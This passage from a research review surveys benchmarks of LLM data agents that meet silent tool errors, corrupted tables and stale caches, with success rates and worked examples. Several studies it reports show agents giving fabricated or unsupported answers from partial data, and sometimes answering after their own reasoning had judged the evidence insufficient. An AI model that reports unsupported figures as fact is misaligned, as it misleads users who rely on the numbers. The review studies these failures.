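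Average retention was lowest, at 18%, when the wrong value was a category that was too broad or too narrow, compared with 61% when it was a similar product or other entity. Agents noticed wrong numbers most often, in 34% of runs, but retention with wrong numbers was still only 30%.

### From noticing an error to using the correction

To recover from a wrong value, an agent has to suspect it, get a better one and then use that. Getting a better value is easy in RITE, because calling the original tool again normally returns correct data. Yet agents called that tool again in only 147 of 1,575 runs with a silent error. The new result matched the correct value in 87 of those 147 runs, and in the other 60 it matched neither the correct value nor the wrong one.

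When agents noticed a problem, they solved 65.5% of tasks if they called the original tool again and 38.7% if they did not.

In one of these failures, Qwen3.6-35B had to find the last viewer comment in part of a broadcast. The recorded history gave start and end times both 140 seconds too late. The agent called the tool again because an identifier was missing, received the correct times and used them to fetch the comments. But it then made up a ten-minute window for the opening of the broadcast and chose a comment from almost an hour before the last one.

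In another case, GLM-5.2 never questioned the wrong value. A user had asked for recommendations based on an interest in CATL, a battery company, and in earning money with AI. The user had read an article categorized as finance and stocks, but the error changed its category to pets and cats. The agent found that the user's videos were comedy and everyday life, took the absence of finance videos as support for an interest in pets, and recommended cat food and litter.

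These experiments are easier than many real situations in one respect, because repeating a call in a real situation may not fix the error. A second call to a stale replica, for example, would not correct Larkfield's balance. Neither AgentCheck nor RITE tests an agent against several connected errors.

### How far to trust RITE's success rates

The language model GLM-5 judged whether each answer in RITE solved the task. To check its judgments, Zhang and colleagues recruited six people and had three of them judge each of 100 runs. At least two of the three accepted the answer in 89 runs, whereas GLM-5 accepted it in 69. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.318, where 1 means perfect agreement.

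The finding that silent errors halve success depends on a strict judge, and the loss might be much smaller with a more lenient one. The sample had 37 runs with silent errors, and the people judging the answers rejected only 11 in the whole sample, so they must have accepted at least 26 of those 37, or 70%. In the full experiment, GLM-5's average success rate for silent errors was about 33%. However, the sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues found that people sometimes accepted answers that addressed the question without fully meeting its requirements.

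The figures for noticing are more secure. People agreed with the automatic label in 87 of the 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.739.

### Telling an agent to check

Zhang and colleagues tested a "State Checker", an extra step in which the model treats each tool result as possibly unreliable and considers whether to verify it, with three models on 81 of the 167 points. All three detected more errors and called the original tool more often, GLM-5.2 more than three times as often. Success rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved no more tasks than without the extra step. The comparison covers only silent errors, so it doesn't show how many needless checks the step causes when the data are correct.

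Agents can often suspect a problem when nothing is wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 tasks and broke or altered one tool result in most runs. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem 91.3% of the time and silently altered values as a problem 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections of altered values may have been false alarms. Telling the agents to check each result made almost no difference to how often they detected silent errors (60.6% without the instruction and 59.6% with it), but Kraishan tried this on only two models from one family.

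A different warning worked much better in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models with and without a prompt that warned of tool failures. When a tool kept silently returning wrong results, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success from 9% to 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 6% to 25%. When the tools worked, both models did almost as well with the warning as without it.

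The kind of error may explain part of the difference. One silent error that Zhu and colleagues describe is a negative stock count, which an alert agent can recognise as impossible. A warning helps less when the wrong value is as believable as the right one.

Kraishan also shows why a single clean run may be a poor baseline. Two clean runs of the same task left the simulated systems in the same final state only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a silently altered value matched a clean run 60.4% of the time, which is within normal variation. The altered values could still have caused harm, because the comparison leaves out what the agent told the user. An agent that reported the wrong balance but changed no records would still match.

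### Which faults do the most harm?

AgentCheck suggests that agents handle execution faults well and bad data badly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, found almost the reverse. They added faults to tool results and to users' messages in existing tests and ran 24 models, whose accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. Among the tool faults, failed calls did the most damage, while incomplete results were relatively mild. (The size of the fall says little about ordinary conditions, because Wang and colleagues tuned the faults to do as much damage as possible to a strong model while keeping the tasks solvable.)

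Much of this disagreement may come from scoring. AgentNoiseBench measures whether the agent completes the task, so an agent that reports a broken tool still fails. The same report would pass in AgentCheck.

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, distinguished these outcomes. Their experiment is also the closest one here to an agent querying a company database. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, a local web server and SQLite databases. In 2,100 runs, Kaynar and colleagues introduced one of nine faults at a chosen tool call. This table shows the percentage of runs with each outcome for four of the faults.

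| Fault | Correct answer | Wrong or unsupported answer | Reported failure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

Agents give far fewer correct answers when permission is refused than with any of the other faults, but they give the most wrong answers when results are partial. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750.

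The 38.3% is probably an underestimate, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs that were meant to return a partial result. In some of these, for example, the original result had only one row.

Kaynar and colleagues changed only what the tool returned at a given point, to check whether the content of the result caused the errors. Agents gave wrong or unsupported answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned a partial result and in 16.0% when it returned a refusal. The difference was small for the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B (37% and 33%), and large for DeepSeek V4 (25% and 0%).

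An instruction to report missing data and never invent values reduced the overall rate of wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it did not help when results were partial. An agent that adds up half the rows has not invented any values and has not detected any missing data to report. Written reasoning seemed to help. When Kaynar and colleagues removed it, wrong answers after partial results rose from 38% to 52%.

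A language model graded these answers too, but it compared them with a known correct answer. Two other models graded a sample of the same runs and agreed with each other 94% of the time, so these results depend less on the choice of judge than RITE's do.

### Faults drawn from public bug reports

The experiments so far use faults that researchers chose. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) instead based their mix of faults on problems that programmers had reported. They used a language model to classify 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or malformed content, and the rest are delays or missing responses. About 91% are permanent, meaning they continue until someone fixes them. The mix probably underrepresents silent errors, because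 people are less likely to notice and report them.

Iannillo and colleagues used their software, MCP-Injector, to apply this mix of faults to 25 tasks. They tested three agent frameworks, each with the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss, an open-weight model. Each combination of task, framework and model ran three times without the injector, three times with an injector that changed nothing, and three times with faults, for 1,350 runs in total. A language model scored the results out of 10. The average score fell from 8.08 with the inactive injector to 3.23 with faults.

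This 60% fall does not measure how well agents judge bad data. Permanent faults affected every tool call from the first onwards, and the most common fault was a permanent explicit error. In runs with that fault, the agent had no working tool and could not have obtained the data however carefully it behaved.

The scoring also penalised some sensible responses. One agent said it could not use the map search, offered to try another approach and scored 0. Another ignored its unit-conversion tool, converted the units from memory and scored 9.3 for completing the task. That may be fine for converting miles to kilometres, but an agent can't work out a customer's balance from memory.

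Iannillo and colleagues found no clear difference in how well the larger and smaller models coped with faults. They compared the share of its fault-free score that each model kept, and the estimated difference was −0.009 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to 0.37). The interval is so wide that either model could have a substantial advantage. Zhu and colleagues tested more models and found some benefit from scale, but the ability to handle faults improved 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task success.

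MCP-Injector provides little evidence about wrong database records specifically. Its "incorrect output" fault replaces about a third of the words in a result with random values, which does not resemble an outdated balance or a wrongly cancelled order. It also has no fault that truncates a result or leaves out rows, which illustrates the wider objection that injected faults omit failures seen in real interfaces.

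## Experiments on data with missing or damaged values

In most of the experiments with altered tool results, the stored data were sound, so an agent could often recover by repeating a call. When the stored data are defective, a repeated call returns the same values, so the agent has to find the problem while working and then either work around it or explain that the data can't answer the question.

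### Questions the data can no longer answer

*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes two existing sets of questions about spreadsheets and CSV files (tables stored as plain text) and changes the files in two ways. In 1,205 tasks, the change removes or contradicts something the answer depends on, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. In the other 1,135, the table looks different but the answer stays the same.

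Five of the seven changes used to make tasks unanswerable remove information: a column, the values in certain cells, a whole file, the evidence for a later step of a calculation, or the headings that show what a spreadsheet's numbers refer to. The other two create conflicts by giving two values for the same fact or giving two different columns the same name. For example, if Larkfield Dental's table had one column for amounts ordered and another for amounts paid, both with the heading "amount", nobody could tell from the table which one to add up.

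Deleting a figure may not make a question unanswerable, because the figure may be recoverable from other columns. Shi and colleagues had one model choose a suitable change for each question, a second edit the files, and a third check whether the question could still be answered. Ten experts then voted on whether the resulting tasks were valid. The researchers kept a task only if at least 90% of the votes judged it valid, which left about 86% of the candidates.

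Eight models worked on the tasks using Python and a command line. On the unanswerable tasks, a language model scored each response 1 for refusing with the right reason and giving no result, 0.5 for mentioning the problem but answering anyway, and 0 for anything else. The refusal score below is the average of these scores, as a percentage. The failure rate comes from the answerable tasks and counts only questions the model had solved before the change.

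| Model | Refusal score, unanswerable tasks (higher is better) | Failure rate, answerable tasks (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 24.2 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.2 | 13.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6.0 | 16.8 |

Even GPT-5.5 failed to give a valid refusal in about two thirds of the unanswerable tasks. Shi and colleagues examined failures on one of the two question sets and found that about three quarters were unsupported answers with no mention of a problem. In some of the others, the model identified the evidence as insufficient but continued anyway.

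Conflicts were by far the hardest to catch. Across all models, the refusal score was 16.49% when something was missing and 0.46% when the data conflicted, and no model scored above 1.54% on conflicts. One likely reason is that code that reads a deleted column stops with an error, while code that reads two contradictory rows runs normally, so the agent would have to compare the rows to notice the conflict.

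The scoring is strict about conflicting data. An agent that reported both possible totals, which is often the most useful response to two conflicting balances, would probably get only half a point because it still gave a result. But the scores are so close to zero that the models can't have done this often.

A prompt that warned of such changes raised the refusal scores significantly, especially for the stronger models, but they remained low.

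### Tables that still contain the answer

The answerable tasks use 12 kinds of change, such as reordering rows, converting units, splitting one table into several linked ones, or adding irrelevant columns. Adding rows explicitly marked as not being real observations was the most damaging change for every model. In Larkfield's case, such a row might be labelled "test entry, not an order", and an agent that adds up the whole column would include it. For seven of the eight models, the next most damaging change was rearranging the data across the sheets of a spreadsheet. Reordering rows or columns did little harm.

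The failure rate isn't adjusted for ordinary variation between runs, but the rate under the mildest changes gives a rough idea of how large that variation is. Failures were 2.82 times as common under the hardest group of changes as under the mildest.

Refusing an answerable task also counts as a failure. GPT-5.5 refused most often and had a somewhat higher failure rate than Claude Sonnet 5, so some of its failures may have been needless refusals.

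### Noticing a hazard that nobody has named

An agent may overlook a problem that it could have handled if someone had pointed it out. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman measured separately how well agents notice problems and how well they handle them. Their test, DiscRun-Bench, has 33 variants of data-preparation tasks, grouped into ten families, which use data such as river-flow measurements, US loan records and World Bank statistics. Each family has one variant with no hint and two or three others, most of which direct the agent to a particular hazard.

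The hazards include unconverted units, partial coverage and disagreements between sources. One family uses a file of past members of the S&P 500 share index that lists each date's companies in a single comma-separated cell. An agent that read only the first company in each cell would produce a normal-looking table that tracks one company instead of the index.

Fixed rules compare the agent's data with the correct values, and a keyword search checks whether its written answer mentions the hazard. An agent that gets the numbers right can therefore still lose marks for not telling the user about a gap in the data.

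Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, mentioned 57.1% of the hazards when the prompt named none of them. When the prompt directed it to a specific hazard, it mentioned that hazard 75.9% of the time, still leaving out about a quarter of the hazards it had been told about.

The miss rate varied widely around this average, depending on the hazard. Haiku missed a unit conversion in 1 of 19 cases, but in all 18 cases where the data did not match the documented format, it failed to mention the mismatch. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost the same, missing 0 of 19 unit conversions and 18 of 19 format mismatches.

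Chen and Arifuzzaman then added a planning step, in which the model lists the goals, the likely input files and the topics its answer should cover. Another step checks the finished answer and can send it back for correction.

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Hazards mentioned, none named | Hazards mentioned, hazard named |
|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 57.1% | 75.9% |
| With planning and checking | 73.9% | 93.4% |

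The new loop helped by a similar amount in both columns, so telling the agent about the hazard still helped. A user who knows that last week's web orders are missing should say so, even to an agent that plans carefully.

Part of the improvement may come from a formatting repair unrelated to hazards. In 22 of 147 runs, Haiku put an acceptable answer inside an extra layer of formatting. The original harness rejected these answers, and the new one accepts them. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 48% of the gain in overall task score to this repair, 57% to planning and only 6% to the correction step, with some tasks getting worse. They could not measure how much the repair raised the share of hazards mentioned.

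Kraishan found that telling agents to check each result made almost no difference. A planning step is a more specific instruction, which may explain why it worked better here. The planning step did not help two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. More documentation did not reliably help either. Sonnet passed 70% of the variants with hints when it had only the data files, and 57% when it also had the full documentation.

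Every family contains at least one real hazard, and the scores don't penalise false alarms.

### Names that no longer match

*Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents RetailBridge, a test with 1,680 questions about a simulated shop with 16 sellers, 96 buyers and 6,378 orders. Answering them may require both database tables and text, such as reviews and customer inquiries. The simulated records are clean, so the researchers also ran a smaller test with noise. They altered 25% of the records for each type of noise: variant spellings of names and categories, mixed date formats, blank names, and typos or slang in text.

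On a subset of 200 questions, the score of the paper's own agent, RetailRAG, fell from 0.410 (82 correct answers) on clean data to 0.230 (46 correct answers) on corrupted data. This was mainly because the agent treated corrupted names and categories as exact keys, so it missed records.

Misspelt names can badly distort totals. If a seller has 20 orders and each has a 25% chance of a misspelt name, an exact search has only about a 0.3% chance (0.75^20) of finding all 20. It will usually find about 15 and return a believable total that is about a quarter too low. Questions about a single record are less affected, because the name is intact three times out of four.

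RetailRAG's repair step looks for signs such as an empty result or a total of zero, so it may miss a search that finds only 15 of 20 orders. The tables also contain seller and product identifiers, so an agent could look up a seller's identifier and search with that instead of the name. This works only if the identifiers are intact.

In many companies, each system writes order numbers in its own way. Suppose an agent takes Larkfield's November order numbers from the sales system and uses them to look up the order amounts in the billing system.

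| Sales system | Billing system | Amount | Exact match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 1041 | $400 | Yes |
| 1047 | 1O47 (letter O) | $250 | No |
| 1052 | 1052 | $600 | Yes |
| 1058 | INV-1058 | $150 | No |
| 1063 | 1063 | $300 | Yes |

An ordinary SQL join keeps only the rows that match in both tables, so it returns three orders worth $1,300 instead of five worth $1,700, with no error. If the billing system had put "INV-" before every number, the join would have returned nothing, and the agent would have had a reason to investigate. A `LEFT JOIN` keeps all five orders and leaves the amount blank where it finds no match. The agent can also detect the loss by counting the rows before and after the join.

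### The Data Agent Benchmark

The Data Agent Benchmark (DAB) by Ma and colleagues tests this kind of join on a larger scale. They first spent about two months on interviews and analysis with six companies that were building data agents, in technology, finance, food services, e-commerce, business software and healthcare. Analysts and engineers at each company supplied the questions their users ask, the layout of their databases, and the steps for answering each question by hand.

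Four difficulties kept coming up: the data were spread over several database systems, identifiers differed between systems, important facts were buried in free text, and some questions needed knowledge that the data did not contain. For instance, an agent can't work out from the tables that the project-management company counts a deal as "at risk" if it has less than a 50% chance of succeeding and closes within 30 days, or if the account has billing problems or declining use.

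The companies' data were private, so Ma and colleagues reproduced these difficulties in public datasets, spending about 50 hours on each. They split every dataset between at least two database systems and then damaged many of the columns:

- In a set of book reviews, they moved each book's language and publication date into a sentence of free text and deleted the original columns.
- In a set of US government contracts, they wrote amounts in many different ways, so that $1,500,000 might appear as "1.5M", as words, or as a sum of two smaller amounts.
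- They added varying prefixes to some identifiers, and in others swapped characters that look alike, such as 0 and O, with a probability of about 10% per character.

They damaged each table separately, so the same identifier can differ between tables. Suppose an identifier has six characters that each have a 10% chance of being swapped. A given character still matches if it was swapped in both tables or in neither, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. The chance that all six match is 0.82^6, or about 30%, so an exact join would lose about 70% of the rows.

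The first version of DAB had 54 queries, and the best agent answered 38% of them correctly. The latest version has 104 queries over 17 datasets. GPT-5.5 did best with 57%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 48%. These figures are averages over five attempts. The rise from 38% to 57% doesn't measure progress precisely, because the queries changed as well as the models.

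Others have reported higher scores. The leaderboard page, EPIC Data Lab and Hasura PromptQL's *Data Agent Benchmark*, is open to submissions from anyone and describes the 54-query version. In June 2026, Suraj-gameramp (2026) submitted *[Leaderboard] SCRIBE (Actioneer)*, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7, with a score of 71.99%. An earlier entry had claimed 83.87%, but the benchmark's maintainers reviewed it for possible leakage of information that gave away answers. The corrected entry was still awaiting acceptance, as was esagduyu (2026), *[Leaderboard] LabRat (Claude Sonnet 4.6)*, which reported 58.01% on the older queries without hints.

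### Why agents fail on DAB

Ma and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify 196 wrong answers. It attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a bad plan and only 11% to choosing the wrong table or column. GPT-5.4 attributed 44% to implementation and 42% to planning. In both classifications, agents usually chose the right data.

Agents relied on regular expressions, which find text that fits a fixed pattern, and faulty implementation often meant that the pattern was too simple. None of the patterns covered every form of date in the patent records, such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and no agent solved a patent query in the main test. In a set of cancer records, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". One agent truncated its own data by fetching only 200 reviews and 500 books when the question required all of them.

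Shreya Shankar, one of DAB's creators, has also said that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to the plan after the data contradicted it, according to hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*. Shi and colleagues saw much the same in TrustDABench, where models that found a calculation that ran tended to finish it without checking whether the data supported it.

In the main test, agents also received hints that described the damage and defined specialised terms. Removing the hints changed the average score by no more than four points, because large effects in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without hints.

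| Dataset | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (with / without) | GPT-5.5 (with / without) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (with / without) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 datasets | 48 / 50 | 57 / 58 | 52 / 48 |
| Music sales | 13 / 0 | 67 / 27 | 73 / 27 |
| City projects | 32 / 50 | 20 / 48 | 34 / 48 |
| Government contracts | 34 / 40 | 50 / 38 | 40 / 42 |

Hints helped every agent on the music sales dataset, where the same song appears under different spellings, although that dataset has only three queries. They made every agent worse on the city projects dataset. Ma and colleagues explain that a hint covers a whole dataset and can mislead an agent on a query it doesn't apply to. In one case, an agent had the right answer but switched to a wrong one after reading a hint about damaged identifiers that was irrelevant to the query.

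Claude and Gemini did more work on the government contracts when given hints. Gemini averaged 48.9 tool calls per attempt with hints and 22.7 without, but scored slightly lower with them. Knowing that identifiers are damaged is not enough if the agent can't match them up again. This also helps explain why hints look more useful in DiscRun-Bench, where they point to a hazard in the task at hand and the agent gets credit for mentioning it.

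### Artificial damage and real company data

The RetailBridge test asks the same questions on clean and noisy data, so the agent's fall of 18 percentage points is good evidence that noise hurts it. For DAB, Ma and colleagues did not report the agents' results on undamaged data. GPT-5.5 failed 43% of its attempts, and some of those would probably have failed even on undamaged data.

These tests don't measure how often real data have a given defect. Choi and colleagues chose 25% to compare types of noise, not to reflect the error rate in real records. A third of the unanswerable tasks in TrustDABench involve a missing column only because that change suited many of the questions. With fewer conflicts in the mix, every model's refusal score would be higher.

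Experiments also tend to scatter artificial damage evenly, while real damage often has a single cause. A failed import can remove every web order from one night, and a software change can alter the format of every identifier after a certain date. This kind of damage may be easier to spot, since a night with no web orders looks odd, and easier to repair with one rule. It can also do more harm, because the missing orders may all come from the same kind of customer.

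Ma and colleagues deliberately made the damage in DAB hard to repair. In some columns, they used so many variations that no short rule could clean the data. By contrast, an analyst at the project-management company planned to match many customer names by only removing endings such as "Inc" and ignoring capital letters, although some names needed looser matching.

But DAB is easier than company work in other ways. Every query has one fixed answer, and the agents only read data. A response also passes if it contains the right answer alongside wrong information, though a real user would have to work out which part to believe.

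## Experiments on data that change over time

The tests with missing or damaged values use files that don't change. A value that is correct when the agent reads it is still correct when the answer is graded, so answers can't be stale unless researchers insert an old value by hand, as AgentCheck does. Inserting old values doesn't show how often values go out of date or what keeps them current. Studying that requires data that change and a record of what was true at each moment.

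### A ledger of true values

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulates a company that manages software licences. A program generates hires, departures, licence reassignments, price changes and contract renewals day by day, and records each one in a dated ledger. It can use the ledger to rebuild the company's four data sources as they stood on any date: a warehouse of past purchases and usage, a database of current users and licences, a simulated online service limited to 60 requests a minute, and a set of contracts written in prose.

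The agent gets much of its data from a cache. A program marks each answer without using a language model. It works out the correct answer from the ledger twice, once for the time of the question and once for the time when the cache last refreshed the data the agent used.

| Correct at the time of the question? | Correct when the cache last refreshed? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Correct |
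| No | Yes | Freshness error |
| No | No | Reasoning error |

If an agent reported on 1 December that Larkfield Dental owed $1,700, it would be making a freshness error, because the figure was true when the replica last updated. If it found both balances and added them to get $2,600, it would be making a reasoning error, because Larkfield never owed that much.

ChurnBench can mislabel an error when an answer combines data of different ages. Suppose a team had 10 licences at $20 each a week ago and now has 12 at $25, so the total cost has risen from $200 to $300. An agent that reads the new number of licences and the old price from a cache will answer $240, which was never correct. ChurnBench would label this a reasoning error, although the agent's arithmetic was right and the mistake came from the old price. It may therefore undercount freshness errors.

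### Refresh schedules and cache age

Singh and colleagues expected answers to get worse as the cache got older. They asked one agent 180 questions, giving it a cache built either 1 day or 28 days earlier. In half the runs, the cache refreshed each kind of data on a schedule. The table shows the number of freshness errors.

| | Built 1 day earlier | Built 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshed on a schedule | 7 | 4 |
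| Never refreshed | 7 | 45 |

Accuracy with the 28-day cache was 36.7% without the refresh schedule and 65.0% when the schedule was used. Singh and colleagues conclude that refresh scheduling, not cache age, determines how stale the data are. This is true only because they measure cache age from the day the cache was first built. After 28 days of daily refreshes, the cached values are about a day old. The age of each value still matters a great deal, as the 45 errors show.

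The errors with the 28-day cache also depended on how often the data changed:

| Data | Refresh interval | Age with schedule | Errors with schedule | Errors without (all data 29 days old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 5 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 29 days | 0 | 0 |

Contract terms were 29 days old in both cases but caused no errors, because contracts rarely changed. Singh and colleagues infer that the risk of errors depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change.

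The difference between 4 and 45 errors is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences mean little. For example, prices caused six errors with the one-day cache and only four when they were five days old. The experiment also used only one model, one agent design and one simulated company. It measured how an old cache affects answers, not whether agents can recognise old data. The 65.0% accuracy is a poor measure of agents' ability, because the system had no prepared query for the figures requested in 109 of the 180 questions, and those questions produced most of the reasoning errors.

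### Why one expiry time does not suit every field

The probability that a copy of a field is out of date depends on the copy's age and how often the field changes. If the field changes at random, at an average rate of *λ* times a day, the probability that it doesn't change in *t* days is exp(−*λt*). The probability that a copy *t* days old is out of date is therefore 1 − exp(−*λt*).

A seven-day-old copy of a field that changes 0.1 times a day on average is out of date with probability 1 − exp(−0.7), or about 50%. For a field that changes once a year on average, the probability is 1 − exp(−7/365), or about 2%.

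| Average rate of change | Copy 1 day old | Copy 7 days old | Copy 30 days old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 times a day | 9.5% | 50% | 95% |
| Once a year | 0.3% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Suppose a company wants every copy to have at most a 5% chance of being out of date. It needs to fetch the first field about every 12 hours, but the second can wait almost 19 days. If the company used a 12-hour expiry for every field, it would fetch the second field more than 36 times as often as needed. With a 19-day expiry, a copy of the first field would have an 85% chance of being out of date by the time it expired.

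These probabilities apply just before a copy is refreshed. The average risk is lower because queries arrive throughout the period between refreshes. With a weekly refresh, a query at a random moment has about a 28% chance of getting an outdated value for the fast-changing field.

A total is much more likely to be out of date than a single value. If a total adds up 100 prices that each change independently once a year on average, the chance that at least one has changed within a week is 1 − exp(−700/365), or about 85%. This may explain why 14 of the 15 freshness errors across all ChurnBench runs with scheduled refreshes came from questions about the total spending of a cost centre or which centre spent the most.

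Real changes are less random than the formula assumes. A supplier may change all its prices on the first of the month, so a copy from 31 January is unreliable the next day, even if prices rarely change. Rates of change also differ between records within a field, since an active customer's balance changes far more often than a dormant one's. A company with a log of past changes can measure these rates instead of guessing them.

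### When agents refetch

An agent's conversation may also contain old data. If a user asks about a balance and later returns with another question about it, the agent must decide whether to reuse the first result or call the tool again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) compared agents' choices with what people would want them to do.

The experiment used 1,864 synthetic conversations, each ending with a question that an earlier tool result could answer. Each conversation had three versions, with different time gaps before the last question. For fast-changing information, such as share prices, the gaps averaged 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours. For slow-changing information, such as airline baggage rules, they averaged 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months.

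At least five people judged each version. They could choose a direct answer or a new tool call, or say they were unsure but leaned one way. Cheng and colleagues threw out surveys with repeated contradictions, such as choosing a new call after a short gap but not after a much longer one. Of the 5,592 versions, they then kept only the 3,016 on which people clearly agreed, so the test leaves out the hardest decisions.

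The score is the average of how often a model calls the tool when people want it to and how often it refrains when they don't. A model that always calls the tool, never calls it, or guesses at random scores 50%.

Of the 18 models tested, the best scored just over 55% when the messages had no timestamps. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when messages had timestamps, whether or not people saw a need for the calls. They also made more calls in longer conversations, even when a similar amount of time had passed, so they may have been treating the number of messages as a rough measure of the data's age.

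The models that wrote out their reasoning seldom considered the time. The Qwen3 models mentioned timestamps in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces. Stating the elapsed time for the models, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most four percentage points, so the arithmetic of working it out wasn't the main obstacle.

A short reminder to be aware of the time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most other models. Training worked better than prompting. Cheng and colleagues trained five open-weight models, with at most 8 billion parameters each, using direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. They gave the most weight to cases where people agreed most. After training, all five models matched people's choices much more closely in 26 scenarios not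 used in training.

An agent can match people's choices and still be wrong. The conversations come with no record of the underlying data, so the study can't show whether a reused value had changed. People may also misjudge how fast company data change, and an agent trained to copy them would make the same mistakes.

### Newer models and the passage of time

Cheng and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier. Later studies have tested newer models, but on related abilities rather than on whether they choose to refetch data. For example, the forum post *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports how well coding agents predict the length of their own runs. GPT-5.5 predicted an average of 72 minutes for runs that took an average of 17.5 minutes. An agent could predict run lengths badly and still refetch an account balance it retrieved yesterday.

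A closer comparison is *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, in which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes about a dated event, such as a health check on 6 May. The user came back after that date and asked how to spend the evening. The agents had a clock tool, but the notes did not show whether the user had attended.

The four models that showed their reasoning nearly always checked the clock. Yet of the 92 answers that followed a clock check and could be clearly classified, 42 still treated the event as upcoming. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 answers, and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in none of 21. Across three versions of the test, 120 answers treated a past event as upcoming, and in 116 of them the model had already written in its reasoning that the date had passed.

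When Su and colleagues gave the models a note saying that the event's date had passed, the error disappeared. Stating the elapsed time barely helped in the refetching study, but there the model still had to judge whether the information was likely to have changed, a judgment that the note about the event made unnecessary.

It also exposed a different error. About half of the answers then contained wording, sometimes hedged, associated with a completed event, although nothing showed that the user had gone. An agent querying a database could similarly assume that a delivery had arrived because its planned date had passed. The study used synthetic Chinese conversations covering 19 types of event, so it can't show how common either error is in company work.

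Agents can also rely on outdated knowledge of their tools. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), some commands stop working partway through a task. Claude Sonnet 5 tried outdated commands an average of 2.33 times per task, compared with 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Adding a memory that stored earlier findings reduced Gemini's average to 0.44 but raised the average for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2.38 to 2.76.

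### Old and new versions side by side

A memory that only adds notes will eventually contain several versions of the same fact. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, tested retrieval from such a memory using 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete rode for. Sentences stating each fact enter the memory in date order, followed by a question about the current value. Both "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" match a question about Sagan's team equally well. An ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated sentence first on 53% of the 468 test questions.

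Murshed then compared two better systems. Both identify the person or organisation in the question and put the newest matching sentence first. One keeps every old version of a fact, while the other overwrites the fact when a new version arrives. They returned the same first sentence for all 468 questions, and that sentence was current for 98.9% of them, so the two systems would score the same on a test that checked only the first result.

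A language model, called the reader, then answered each question from the top five sentences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Reader | Dates shown? | Old versions kept | Old versions overwritten | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 32.7 | 98.3 | 65.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | No | 68.4 | 97.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 98.3 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | Yes | 95.7 | 97.2 | 1.5 |

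The gap comes from the other four sentences. When the system keeps old versions, they appear below the current one and contradict it. To isolate this effect, Murshed tested the readers on short contexts written for the purpose. Qwen was right 99.1% of the time when given only the current sentence. Its accuracy fell to 85.0% when one outdated sentence came before the current one and to 31.4% when it came after, so Qwen mostly repeated whichever version came last. GLM was less sensitive to order, scoring 63.7% with the outdated sentence first and 59.2% with it last.

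This failure is due more to missing dates than to poor judgement. A reader model can't tell which of two undated sentences about Sagan's team is current unless it learned the answer in training or has information about how the list is sorted. Adding the year almost eliminated the gap for both reader models.

### From agent memory to database records

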